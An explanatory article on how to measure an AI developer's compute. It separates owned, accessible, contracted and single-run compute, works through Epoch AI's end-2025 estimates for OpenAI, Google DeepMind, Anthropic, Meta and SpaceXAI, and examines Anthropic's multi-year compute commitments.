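# Owned, contracted or usable: which compute figure measures an AI developer's capability

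## What does it mean for an AI developer to have compute?

AI compute is the capacity of specialised chips to do the arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind need very large amounts of it, and outsiders often use the amount a company "has" as a rough guide to what it can build. But having a chip can mean owning it, renting it, holding a contract for its delivery in two years, or being able to use it for one job but not another.

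These relations can give very different totals. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, puts Google's holdings at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of about 5 million H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of comparison. OpenAI owned almost none. Yet the two companies' researchers probably had similar amounts to work with. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.74 million H100s for OpenAI and 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab. The range for DeepMind is 1.0 to 2.5 million, so it is unclear which lab had more. Even the top of that range is about half of what Google owned.

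### What the chips do and who holds them

Training a model for release is a small part of a developer's research and development (R&D). Before that run, researchers test ideas at many scales, generate synthetic data and train models that are never released. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs for OpenAI's released models accounted for roughly a tenth of the $5 billion the company spent on R&D compute in 2024.

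Running the finished model for users, called inference, also takes compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's 2025 compute was split about evenly between R&D and inference. Less than a third of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Anthropic's prospectus describes compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Capacity that a developer can move between research and serving customers is worth more to it than capacity tied to one use.

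Several companies may stand between the chip factory and the AI model. A chip maker such as Nvidia sells the chips to an owner. A compute provider, or cloud company, rents out capacity, usually on chips it owns. The developer trains and runs its models on that capacity. OpenAI, for example, rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs instead belong to parent companies that own chips and allot some to their labs.

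Few of these companies have only one role. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and gives some to DeepMind, which competes with Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic and that both, along with Microsoft, sell it computing power, resell its Claude models and compete with it. SpaceX is the parent of a frontier developer, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) reports that SpaceX nevertheless agreed in May 2026 to rent all of its Colossus 1 data center to Anthropic.

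The owner of the chips need not be a technology company. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026), relaying a report in Fortune, describes a $63 billion deal in which banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company. That company will buy Broadcom chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027. Epoch AI attributes ownership informally, by who controls the chips, and warns readers not to use its figures to value a company's assets. It credits rented cloud chips to the cloud company, a rule that fits poorly when the owner is a financing company that exists to serve one customer.

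### The units

The number of chips is a poor measure of compute because chips differ so much in capacity. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them than in the quarter before, but the combined computing capacity of the chips shipped doubled because newer chips are more powerful, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

The H100-equivalent (H100e) corrects for this. A chip's value in H100e is the peak number of 8-bit operations it can do per second, divided by the H100's 1,979 trillion. Multiplying that value by the number of chips gives the total. "8-bit" is the precision of the numbers, and Epoch AI uses the 16-bit speed for chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic. One Google TPUv7 is about 2.3 H100e, and one Amazon Trainium2 is about 0.66.

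This rating measures only arithmetic speed. Memory, networking and software also affect how much of that speed a developer gets in practice. Epoch AI calls the conversion approximate and considers it most accurate for training, where arithmetic is more often the bottleneck than memory bandwidth. The H800, which Nvidia designed to comply with US export controls, has the H100's peak speed but slower memory and slower links between chips, yet the formula counts it as one full H100e. Denain and Wu assume that the main phase of training on H800s achieves 15% to 35% of the rated 16-bit speed. Since the 16-bit rating is half the 8-bit one, an H800 would perform between 7.5% and 17.5% of the operations that its H100e rating implies.

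Companies are more willing to disclose electricity use than chip counts. IT power is the peak draw of the computing equipment in a data center, excluding cooling and other overheads. A figure in gigawatts may instead refer to the draw of the whole site, which in Epoch AI's model can be 1.1 to 1.7 times as high. Two developers with the same IT power may also have very different computing capacity, because some chips are more efficient than others. The same model assumes that a megawatt of IT power can run about 690 H100s, or enough of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips to provide the computing capacity of about 1,200 H100s.

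H100e and gigawatts both describe a fleet at one moment. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that the run performs. FLOP/s is the rate, in operations per second. A run's total FLOP is the number of chips it uses multiplied by the peak FLOP/s of each chip, the share of that peak the run achieves (its utilisation), and the run's length in seconds. Fleet size alone therefore doesn't determine a run's total, since a developer might give a run a tenth of its chips for a month or half of them for four months.

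Money is the remaining unit, and often the only one in a company's accounts. Denain and Wu convert between operations and dollars as follows:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

At $2 an hour per H800, a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $16 million at 35% utilisation and about $37 million at 15%. Prices also vary, especially between companies that rent chips and companies that own them. The research firm SemiAnalysis, which Epoch AI cites, estimates that an hour on a TPUv7 costs 44% less than an hour on a GB200 of similar rated speed, and Google doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. Comparing budgets will therefore tend to understate DeepMind's compute relative to OpenAI's.

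### From owned chips to usable ones

Four figures can lie behind the statement that a developer has so much compute:

- Owned compute is the chips that belong to a company, whoever uses them and whether or not anyone has installed them.
- Accessible compute is the working capacity that a developer can direct to its own research, training and inference now, whether it owns that capacity, rents it or receives it from a parent company.
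- Contracted compute is the capacity that other companies have promised a developer under signed agreements, delivered or not.
- Single-run compute is the part of accessible compute that a developer can put into one training run.

Accessible compute includes the chips that the developer or its parent owns, except those that are not yet running, those that the company rents to others, and those that it uses for other business. It also includes whatever the developer rents from outside.

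Chips that have been sold but are not yet running can be a large share of the total. Epoch AI mostly counts a chip as owned once the chip maker books the sale. This happens on delivery to the immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers, and the chip must still be installed. CoreWeave once described a gap of about three months between delivery and first income, and later described one of weeks. Sales are growing so fast that the chips sold in even a short period are a large share of all those in existence. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these would have been running if the delay was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two.

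For Google at the end of 2025, Epoch AI's central estimates give the following chain.

| Step | Million H100e |
|---|---|
| Chips that Google owned | 4.98 |
| Less chips not yet running | −1.56 |
| Chips in operation | 3.42 |
| Less cloud capacity for outside customers and other developers' models | about −1.1 |
| Less Google's other business, such as ad recommendation | about −0.7 |
| Accessible to DeepMind | 1.58 |

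(Each line is the median of a simulation or follows from such medians, so the column does not add up exactly.) The division between DeepMind and the rest of Google involves a good deal of guesswork, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and accounts for much of the wide range around the result.

OpenAI's calculation is much shorter because it owns almost no compute, has nothing to subtract and rents about 1.74 million H100e. Meta's includes every kind of step except renting out. By the end of 2025, the company owned about 2.3 million H100e, used a large part of them to recommend posts and advertisements, and had signed contracts to rent more. Even Google has a deal to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX, starting in October 2026.

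Contracted compute includes capacity that a developer will only receive in the future. It overlaps with accessible compute, because the chips a developer rents today are also under contract, but much of a large contract may be for data centers that nobody has built yet. The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource* reports that Anthropic has signed deals for chips and computing power worth $895.4 billion, which run until 2045 and which it mostly has no right to cancel. People with knowledge of its plans expect it to have somewhat more than 3.5 gigawatts in 2026. Anthropic owned almost no chips at the end of 2025, but that may soon change, because the same article reports that it now buys chips directly from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom.

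Single-run compute is smaller than accessible compute, sometimes by a lot. In late 2024, Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for frontier models, when it owned over 700,000 H100e in total. The largest training run it disclosed the following year, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 H100s.

### Three awkward chips

A developer that rents a chip by the hour has access to it for as long as it pays, although the provider owns it. The chip counts toward the developer's accessible compute even when idle, because the figure measures availability rather than work done. The figure doesn't account for how long access will last. A developer with 10,000 chips on hourly terms has the same accessible compute today as one with 10,000 on a five-year contract, but is much less certain of having it next month. The largest developers seldom depend on hourly terms. SemiAnalysis describes five-year contracts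 as typical, and OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long contracts.

If a parent company lends a chip to its lab, the parent owns it and the lab has access to it, but there may be no contract. DeepMind's contracted compute could therefore be zero even if its future supply were as secure as OpenAI's, which makes contracts a bad basis for comparing the two. It is also hard to say which of the parent's chips count as lent to the lab. A chip that writes the AI summaries in Google Search runs DeepMind's model but serves Google's core product. Epoch AI counts it towards DeepMind and leaves out ad recommendation, but concedes that the line between them is not clean. It is doubtful that DeepMind could take that chip from Search for an experiment, and if it could not, the chip would not count on a strict reading of "can direct".

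The same difficulty is sharper when a cloud company sells a lab's model to its own customers, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's models and Amazon with Anthropic's. The cloud company owns the chips that run the model, though the lab may earn money from their use. But the lab may be unable to reassign those chips to research, in which case they are not part of its accessible compute. Epoch AI considers it debatable whether to count such chips and follows each company's own accounting, so its totals include them for Anthropic and probably exclude them for OpenAI. It estimates that the choice could change either company's figure by around 10% to 25%.

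## How can the compute a developer uses be estimated when it owns almost none of it?

Researchers can estimate what Google or Meta owns from the sales that chip makers report. But OpenAI and Anthropic buy almost no chips, and developers rarely disclose exactly which chips they use. Epoch AI therefore estimates a developer's compute from the electricity its chips can draw, the money it pays for them, and the size of the data centers that serve it, all of which grow with the number of chips. For Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, it starts from the parent company's chips and estimates how many go to the lab.

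Each of these calculations has several uncertain inputs, so the researchers give every input a range. A program then draws one value from each range, calculates the lab's compute, and repeats this many times. The central estimate is the median result, and the 90% interval runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) acknowledges that some of the ranges involve guesswork. The reliability of the intervals therefore depends on how well the researchers judged their own uncertainty.

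| Lab | Compute at the end of 2025 (million H100e) | 90% interval | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Power that OpenAI disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI | 0.635 or 0.615 | 0.587–0.787 or 0.551–0.700 | Known data centers |

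All five labs are American, and the estimates don't yet cover the leading Chinese labs. Epoch AI's changelog has one entry, for the first release on 3 September 2026. *AI chips*, a list of Epoch AI's work on the subject, included no revision by late November.

The list included a new index that rates chips for inference by their memory and the links between chips, as well as their arithmetic speed. By this index, capacity for running AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. About half of OpenAI's compute went to inference in 2025, so a total in H100e may be a poor guide to how much inference its chips can do.

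### OpenAI: converting gigawatts into chips

OpenAI is the only one of the five to have published its total power capacity over several years. Its year-end figures are 0.2 GW for 2023, 0.6 GW for 2024 and an estimated 1.9 GW for 2025. The computing capacity this represents depends on the type of chip. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes they stay in OpenAI's fleet for years. Epoch AI also assumes that each year's additions match the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at about that time, excluding those made for the Chinese market.

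Suppose OpenAI added 100 MW in a year when H100s made up 60% of the power draw of the chips Nvidia sold, and older A100s 40%. The method then counts 60 MW of OpenAI's addition as H100s and 40 MW as A100s. Dividing each amount by the power one chip draws, including its share of the server and other computing equipment, gives the number of chips. An H100 draws about 1,450 watts. A GB200, one of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, draws about 2,090 watts but has 2.53 times the capacity, which is why OpenAI's compute grew faster than its power. The power tripled in both 2024 and 2025, while by Epoch AI's estimate the compute roughly quadrupled each year, from 103,000 H100e to 386,000 and then 1.74 million.

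The estimate depends heavily on the assumed mix of chips. If all of OpenAI's power at the end of 2025 had gone to H100s, it would have had about 1.3 million H100e, and if all of it had gone to GB200s, about 2.4 million. The real mix depends partly on how soon chips were put to use after they were sold. Nvidia started selling Blackwell chips around the end of 2024, and Epoch AI assumes that this delay was between half a quarter and two quarters. With a longer delay, fewer of the chips OpenAI added in 2025 would have been Blackwells.

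It is also unclear what OpenAI meant by a gigawatt. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that the figures refer to IT power and a 10% chance that they refer to the whole site's power draw, which would mean fewer chips. It favours IT power partly because the technology industry quotes it more often, and partly because the whole-site reading would leave OpenAI with just over 1 million H100e, which the researchers find surprisingly low. The second reason is weak without separate evidence about how much compute OpenAI has, but OpenAI's spending provides some.

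To get from spending to compute, one divides by the price of renting one H100e for an hour:

compute in H100e = annual rate of spending ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

No power figure exists for Anthropic at the end of 2024, so the estimate depends on spending alone. At $1.95 per H100e-hour, spending $3.58 billion a year pays for about 209,000 H100e. The annual rate must also be estimated, because press reports give calendar-year totals and a fast-growing company spends much more in December than in January. OpenAI's reported cloud bills were $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. From these, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using 1.64 million H100e at the end of 2025, about 6% less than the power method gives.

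The agreement is worse for the end of 2024, when spending implies 506,000 H100e and power implies 384,000. The spending estimate for 2025 also has a wide interval, 1.14 to 2.41 million, so the close match is partly luck. The match is still some evidence for both estimates, because a mistake about what a gigawatt means would affect only the power estimate and a wrong rental price would affect only the spending estimate. Both methods probably leave out the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, so their agreement can't show how many of those chips there are.

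Nvidia's annual report provides a vaguer check. Nvidia wrote that one "AI research and deployment company", which is how OpenAI describes itself, accounted for a "meaningful amount" of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025. OpenAI's fleet would be about 13% of that, which is consistent with a "meaningful amount", but so are many other percentages.

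### Anthropic: relying on a competitor's estimate

Anthropic has published no comparable power figure, so the 1.4 GW in Epoch AI's calculation comes from a memo that OpenAI sent to its investors in April 2026. According to Quartz, OpenAI argued in the memo that its infrastructure gave it a structural lead and that Anthropic was short of compute. Both companies were moving toward public offerings at the time, so OpenAI had a motive to understate Anthropic's compute. Epoch AI allows for this with a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that OpenAI did have significantly more compute, partly because OpenAI had raised about 50% more money in 2025.

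Nvidia's sales mix can't represent Anthropic's chips, because Anthropic also rents Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. The Nvidia and TPU fleets provide similar computing capacity per megawatt, about 977 H100e, so the calculation treats them as one group. Trainium2 provides only 754. If Trainium2 accounts for a share *s* of Anthropic's power, then:

H100e per MW = 754 × *s* + 977 × (1 − *s*)

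With a Trainium2 share of 52% and some allowance for error in the efficiency figures, the simulation gives a median of 865 H100e per MW. Multiplying this by 1,377 MW, the central value for power, gives 1.19 million H100e. Raising the Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate only from 1.3 million to 1.11 million, whereas the estimate almost doubles across the range for power.

The 52% comes mainly from Project Rainier, Amazon's program to build data centers for Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that the project's main campus, in Indiana, had over 600 MW of IT power and about 700,000 Trainium2 chips in late 2025, equivalent to 470,000 H100e. Another Amazon site, in Mississippi, has about 200,000 H100e, and at least one industry analyst says that Anthropic uses it. The two sites suggest that Anthropic had 500,000 to 700,000 H100e of Trainium alone. It also rented many Nvidia chips and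 TPUs elsewhere, so a total above 1 million H100e is plausible.

Counting chips at known sites works less well for estimating a whole fleet. Until March 2026, Epoch AI inferred a total of about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips from the Rainier sites. It lowered the estimate to about 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed its own volumes, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*. The lower figure still fits the estimate for Anthropic. If half of Anthropic's 1.4 GW powered Trainium2 chips, Anthropic was using about 58% of them, which is plausible for by far the chips' largest outside customer.

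### Why Anthropic's bill looks too small

If OpenAI's memo is right, Anthropic had about 75% as much power as OpenAI at the end of 2025. But Anthropic's reported cloud bill for the year, $6.8 billion, was only about 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests several possible explanations: Anthropic's growth may have come late in the year, its chips may be cheaper or less efficient, or the power and spending figures may be based on different accounting.

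Anthropic's prospectus, which became public a few weeks after these estimates, provides a partial check. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on "compute and infrastructure" in 2025. This probably covers almost the same things as the $6.8 billion, a press figure for cloud compute, but under a broader heading. It is an accounting expense for all workloads, and "infrastructure" may include more than chip rental. It excludes the fees that cloud companies keep for selling Anthropic's models, which Anthropic records as a sales cost. The two figures differ by only 8%, less than the 20% error that Epoch AI allowed for, and both are roughly three times the corresponding figure for 2024. Using the larger one raises Anthropic's bill to only 45% of OpenAI's, so most of the conflict remains.

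Timing explains more, because Anthropic's spending came late in the year. Its compute expense was $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and $4.38 billion in the first nine months, according to Sacra. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) supports the nine-month figure, since it reports an increase of $14.4 billion, or 329%, for the same months of 2026. Subtracting the nine-month figure from the annual total leaves $2.95 billion for the last quarter, or 40% of the year's expense.

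But OpenAI's spending also grew during the year. If it grew smoothly, at the pace its annual totals imply, OpenAI would have spent about $5.5 billion in the last quarter, and Anthropic's bill would have been about 54% as large. That is closer to the estimates of compute, which put Anthropic at 68% of OpenAI in H100e. The rest of the gap would disappear if Anthropic paid about a fifth less per H100e-hour than OpenAI, which seems plausible because Anthropic relies heavily on custom chips from Google and Amazon.

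Spending in the last quarter also gives a rough estimate of Anthropic's compute that doesn't depend on OpenAI's memo. Anthropic was spending about $11.8 billion a year, which would pay for about 1.0 million H100e at $1.34 per H100e-hour, the central price that Epoch AI uses for Meta's cloud contracts of the time. Cheaper chips, or growth within the quarter, would raise the number, and spending on things other than chips would lower it. The result is somewhat below the estimate of 1.19 million but well inside its interval.

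### Who counts the chips when a cloud company sells the model?

The comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic also depends on how sales are recorded. When Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Anthropic's Claude models, they bill the customer, keep a fee and pass on the rest, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) describes. Anthropic records the whole sale as revenue, pays for the compute that runs the model, and records the cloud company's fee as an expense.

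OpenAI's arrangement with Microsoft worked differently. Microsoft ran OpenAI's models on its own chips without charging OpenAI for the compute, and until 2026 OpenAI recorded only its 20% share of the revenue. It has received no share since the companies renegotiated in April 2026. Anthropic's compute bill therefore includes the chips that serve customers through Amazon, but OpenAI's doesn't include those that serve customers through Microsoft. Epoch AI follows the companies' accounts, although it isn't certain that OpenAI's gigawatt figure excludes Microsoft's chips.

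The companies now dispute the accounting. OpenAI claimed that Anthropic's annualised revenue in early 2026 would have been $22 billion under OpenAI's accounting rules, instead of $30 billion.

For OpenAI, the chips in question may amount to as much as 25% of its own fleet. Epoch AI had earlier treated 25% as plausible and 50% as the upper bound. For Anthropic, Epoch AI started from a press report that cloud companies kept $360 million in 2025. It assumed that this was 20% to 40% of the sales, which suggested that roughly $1 billion of revenue and about 10% of Anthropic's compute were involved.

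Anthropic's prospectus shows that the earlier estimate used about the right fee but the wrong sales figure. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that Anthropic paid about $351 million in fees, or 16 cents per dollar, on $2.16 billion of sales through Amazon and Google. These sales made up 47% of its revenue. Tom's Hardware calculates that serving customers took at most 44% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2025. If a dollar of cloud sales needs as much compute as a dollar of direct sales, about a fifth of Anthropic's compute served the cloud companies' customers, twice the earlier estimate. This figure is rough because the company that bills a customer may not be the one that controls the chips.

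If both developers were treated the same way, Anthropic would have about 55% of OpenAI's compute, rather than the 68% in the table. Leaving these chips out for both would give Anthropic about 0.95 million H100e against OpenAI's 1.74 million. Counting them for both, with the high estimate for Microsoft, would give 1.19 million against 2.18 million. This assumes that the 1.4 GW in OpenAI's memo covers the chips behind the cloud sales, which is unclear. Anthropic's low spending is also a little harder to explain, because its bill includes a category of compute that OpenAI's leaves out.

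### DeepMind and Meta: dividing a parent company's chips

Google's chips raise a different problem, which is how to divide them. Of the 4.98 million H100e that Google owned, about 3.73 million were TPUs and 1.23 million were Nvidia chips. About 69% of the total, or 3.42 million, was operating at the end of 2025. Epoch AI then calculates DeepMind's part:

DeepMind's compute = operating chips × (cloud half × DeepMind's share of it + internal half × DeepMind's share of it)

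= 3.42 million × (0.50 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.57) ≈ 1.57 million

The simulation's median is 1.58 million.

The even split between Google Cloud and everything else comes from Alphabet's chief financial officer, who said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to Cloud in 2025. It is unclear whether she was measuring power, money or computing capacity.

DeepMind uses part of the cloud half because Google Cloud also sells DeepMind's Gemini models to businesses. Epoch AI reasons that serving these customers probably took less than 1 million H100e, because the investment firm Menlo Ventures ranks Google behind Anthropic and OpenAI in sales of AI to businesses, and Anthropic probably had less than 1 million H100e for all its inference. The rest of the cloud half goes to outside customers and other developers' models. The central guess for DeepMind's share is 35%, with a range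 of 20% to 61%.

The evidence for the internal half comes largely from spending. Alphabet reported $16.8 billion in 2025 for "Alphabet-level activities", which are mainly shared AI research and development. OpenAI's R&D expenses were similar, at $19 billion, and it had about 900,000 H100e for that work. Google probably pays less for each unit of compute, so DeepMind could well have used a comparable amount for research, or about half of the internal chips. The Gemini chatbot and the AI answers in Google Search would need additional chips. Converting dollars to chips is uncertain because the money also pays for staff and data. Epoch AI calculates that if half of it went to compute, at under $1 per H100e-hour, DeepMind had over 1 million H100e for research alone, which the researchers think may be too high.

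SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepMind's training used about 40% of all Google's compute. This is hard to reconcile with the statement that Cloud took half, because training and the chips that run Gemini for consumers could easily use up the other half, leaving nothing for advertising, maps, translation and self-driving cars. Advertising probably needs many chips, since Google's advertising revenue is about the same as Meta's, and recommender systems (models that choose posts and advertisements) take a large share of Meta's chips. The central guess of 57% for DeepMind, with a range of 40% to 81%, is a compromise between these considerations.

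The calculation for Meta is similar, but there is less evidence of how Meta divides its compute. Meta owned about 1.84 million H100e of Nvidia chips and 0.46 million of AMD chips, and about 1.72 million of the total were operating. Epoch AI allots 52% to Meta Superintelligence Labs, with a range of 33% to 81% that it describes as "vibe-sy". Analysts on a podcast in mid-2025 put the share for recommender systems at 50% to 60%, and SemiAnalysis credits the lab with about half of the compute Meta added that year. Meta said only that most of its 2025 capital spending would go to its "core business", which includes more than AI.

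The estimate for Meta also includes about 91,000 rented H100e. Meta had signed large cloud contracts by the end of 2025, but a CoreWeave filing indicates that little of this capacity was running. CoreWeave's revenue was about $2 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and only two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, each accounted for more than a tenth of that. Meta was therefore paying CoreWeave at most $800 million a year, about a third of the full rate under its contract.

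### SpaceXAI: counting known data centers

SpaceXAI is the easiest case, because most of its chips were in two campuses near Memphis, Tennessee, and SpaceX has stated how many chips they hold. At the end of 2025, Colossus 1 had 200,000 H100-generation chips and 30,000 Blackwells, together equivalent to about 276,000 H100s (H100e). The first phase of Colossus 2 added 110,000 GB200s, equivalent to about 278,000 H100e. Other sites and rented capacity, including chips from Oracle, added perhaps 61,000 H100e.

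The main uncertainty is whether part of Colossus 2's second phase was running by the end of December 2025. Epoch AI's model, based on satellite images, shows only the first phase in January 2026, so the researchers put the chance at one in three. This gives a central estimate of 635,000 H100e. Epoch AI gave 615,000 in its launch announcement. The three amounts add up to that figure without the second phase, which may explain the difference. SpaceXAI is probably fifth with either number.

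### Disclosures and guesses

OpenAI's gigawatts, SpaceX's chip counts, Amazon's Trainium2 total, Google's statement about Cloud and Anthropic's compute expense all come from the companies themselves. Some of these figures are imprecise. For example, OpenAI rounds to the nearest tenth of a gigawatt, which hardly matters for 1.9 GW but means its 2023 figure of 0.2 GW could be off by a quarter. OpenAI's cloud bills come from press reports, as Anthropic's did before its prospectus. The totals for Google's and Meta's chips are estimates, derived mostly from chip makers' revenue.

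The mix of chips OpenAI rents, the delay before chips start working and the price of an H100e-hour are informed guesses. The shares of compute that DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs receive are much rougher guesses. If Google's operating fleet is 3.42 million H100e, a plausible overall share of 32% to 67% gives DeepMind about 1.1 million to 2.3 million. Even if that share were disclosed, uncertainty about how many chips were operating would still leave a range of about 1.2 million to 2.1 million.

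Anthropic's prospectus lists the four kinds of chips the company uses but, as Tom's Hardware reports, gives neither each kind's share nor its power in gigawatts. The prospectus therefore provides no figure to replace OpenAI's estimate.

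## How much contracted compute will a developer be able to use, and when?

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 10 November. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), the amended prospectus showed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About 8% of this, $70.7 billion, is due in the year to September 2027. Much of the rest runs to 2045.

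These totals are what Anthropic has agreed to pay over many years. The compute it can use in a given year depends on how much its suppliers have promised for that year and whether they deliver on time.

### What a contract promises

A compute contract may set a minimum payment, an amount of capacity, a delivery schedule, conditions under which either side can withdraw, and options to expand. Announcements often give only one or two of these.

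Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon's cloud business between May 2026 and April 2036. Under this take-or-pay commitment, Anthropic owes Amazon any shortfall, as Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains, and it can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach. Investors can tell from the minimum how much money Amazon should receive, but not how much capacity will be ready in, say, 2028.

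Other suppliers carry more of the risk. Tom's Hardware reports that Nscale, a smaller cloud company, bills Anthropic only for capacity it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted. Either side can cancel $34.9 billion of a $41.3 billion deal with another provider, Lambda, if Lambda doesn't secure the lease on a facility in time. The AMD agreement should exceed $20 billion but contains no fixed dollar commitment, and Anthropic can leave its SpaceX lease on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Terms like Nscale's protect Anthropic's money if the chips are late, but Anthropic would still be short of compute.

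### From dollars to gigawatts

InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude* puts the Amazon agreement at up to 5 GW of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips. That figure is a maximum, and the companies aimed for only about 1 GW in 2026.

The $110 billion is hard to compare with either number, because money spread over several years pays for gigawatt-years, meaning one gigawatt for one year. Epoch AI's central estimates for the end of 2025 provide a rough price. Anthropic's fleet had about 865 H100e per megawatt, and large cloud contracts of the time cost about $1.34 per H100e-hour:

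cost of 1 GW for a year = 865,000 H100e × 8,760 hours × $1.34 ≈ $10 billion

At that price, the $110 billion minimum buys 11 gigawatt-years, or an average of 1.1 GW over the ten years. Running at the 5 GW ceiling for the whole period would cost about $500 billion. Trainium chips may well be cheaper, but even at half the price the minimum would buy an average of only 2.2 GW, less than half the ceiling.

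The price is plausible. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a five-year lease for more than 1 GW of Google's TPUs, financed with $34.5 billion of debt. Spread over the lease, that is about $7 billion a year for the equipment, before interest and the cost of the data centers.

Converting the gigawatts into computing capacity also requires assumptions about chip efficiency and whether the figures measure IT power or the power drawn by whole sites. At Trainium2's efficiency of 754 H100e per megawatt, 1 GW of IT power is about 754,000 H100e and 5 GW is about 3.8 million. If the 5 GW covers whole sites, the IT power would be 2.9 to 4.5 GW, and the total would be 2.2 to 3.4 million H100e. Newer Trainium chips should raise these numbers.

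Amazon has delivered some of the capacity. Heffernan's *SpaceX* cites a figure from Epoch AI's database, which puts Project Rainier's Indiana campus at 910 MW in operation on 6 October 2026. That is about 300 MW more than in late 2025, when the campus had over 600 MW. If the target for 2026 meant 1 GW in total, Amazon has probably reached it, since it has other Trainium sites. If the target meant 1 GW of new capacity, most of it would have to come from those other sites.

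### Why Anthropic's totals differ

Several other totals for Anthropic's commitments are in circulation. They differ partly because Anthropic kept signing contracts, and partly because they count different things.

| Total | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| About $55 billion | End of 2025 | Minimum purchases, without equipment leases |
| $265.6 billion | June 2026 | The same |
| $417 billion | October filing | Agreements made since the end of 2025, lasting 1 to 20 years |
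| About $450 billion | October draft | Cloud agreements, mostly non-cancellable |
| At least $518 billion | September draft | Deals with six partners, including some that Anthropic can leave |
| $542–567 billion | October filing | The $417 billion plus an estimate for more TPUs |
| $782–807 billion | October filing | Every deal named in the filing, at its minimum, maximum or estimated value |
| $900.9 billion | 10 November | Anthropic's own total for purchase commitments and leases |

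Sources disagree on when Anthropic made its $417 billion in commitments. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* reports that Anthropic made them after the end of 2025, whereas UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* reports that they existed on 31 December. The later date must be right, because at the end of 2025 Anthropic had only about $55 billion in minimum purchases and about $50 billion in leases that had not begun. The $542–567 billion total adds to the $417 billion another $125–150 billion for TPU capacity that suppliers would deliver between 2028 and 2031.

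The September figure comes from a confidential draft described in Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. It includes $161.2 billion for Broadcom leases, $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, up to $84.5 billion for SpaceX's AI business, $31.4 billion for Microsoft and about $20 billion for AMD. Without the SpaceX and AMD deals, the total is about $414 billion, or about 80% of the full amount. That matches the share Anthropic must pay regardless of how much it uses, according to the draft.

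The $450 billion figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blogger Zvi. The contracts the report names with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Nscale and Lambda add up to about $338 billion. The remainder is about the size of the SpaceX agreement, so the total appears to leave out the Broadcom leases.

Tom's Hardware produced the $782–807 billion range by adding up every named deal. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* attributes the same upper figure to MarketWatch and warns against treating it as a fixed liability. The sum includes the full $120.5 billion that the SpaceX agreement could cost and the estimate for future TPUs.

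Anthropic's own total is even larger, although it should exclude spending to which the company has not committed. This may be partly because the total includes long leases on buildings and deals that the filing mentions but doesn't describe. The last contract on Tom's Hardware's list ends in 2036, whereas Anthropic's payments run until 2045, and the company has started to lease dedicated data centers as well as chips. A twenty-year lease on a building adds a lot to the total, but the developer must still pay for the chips to put in it.

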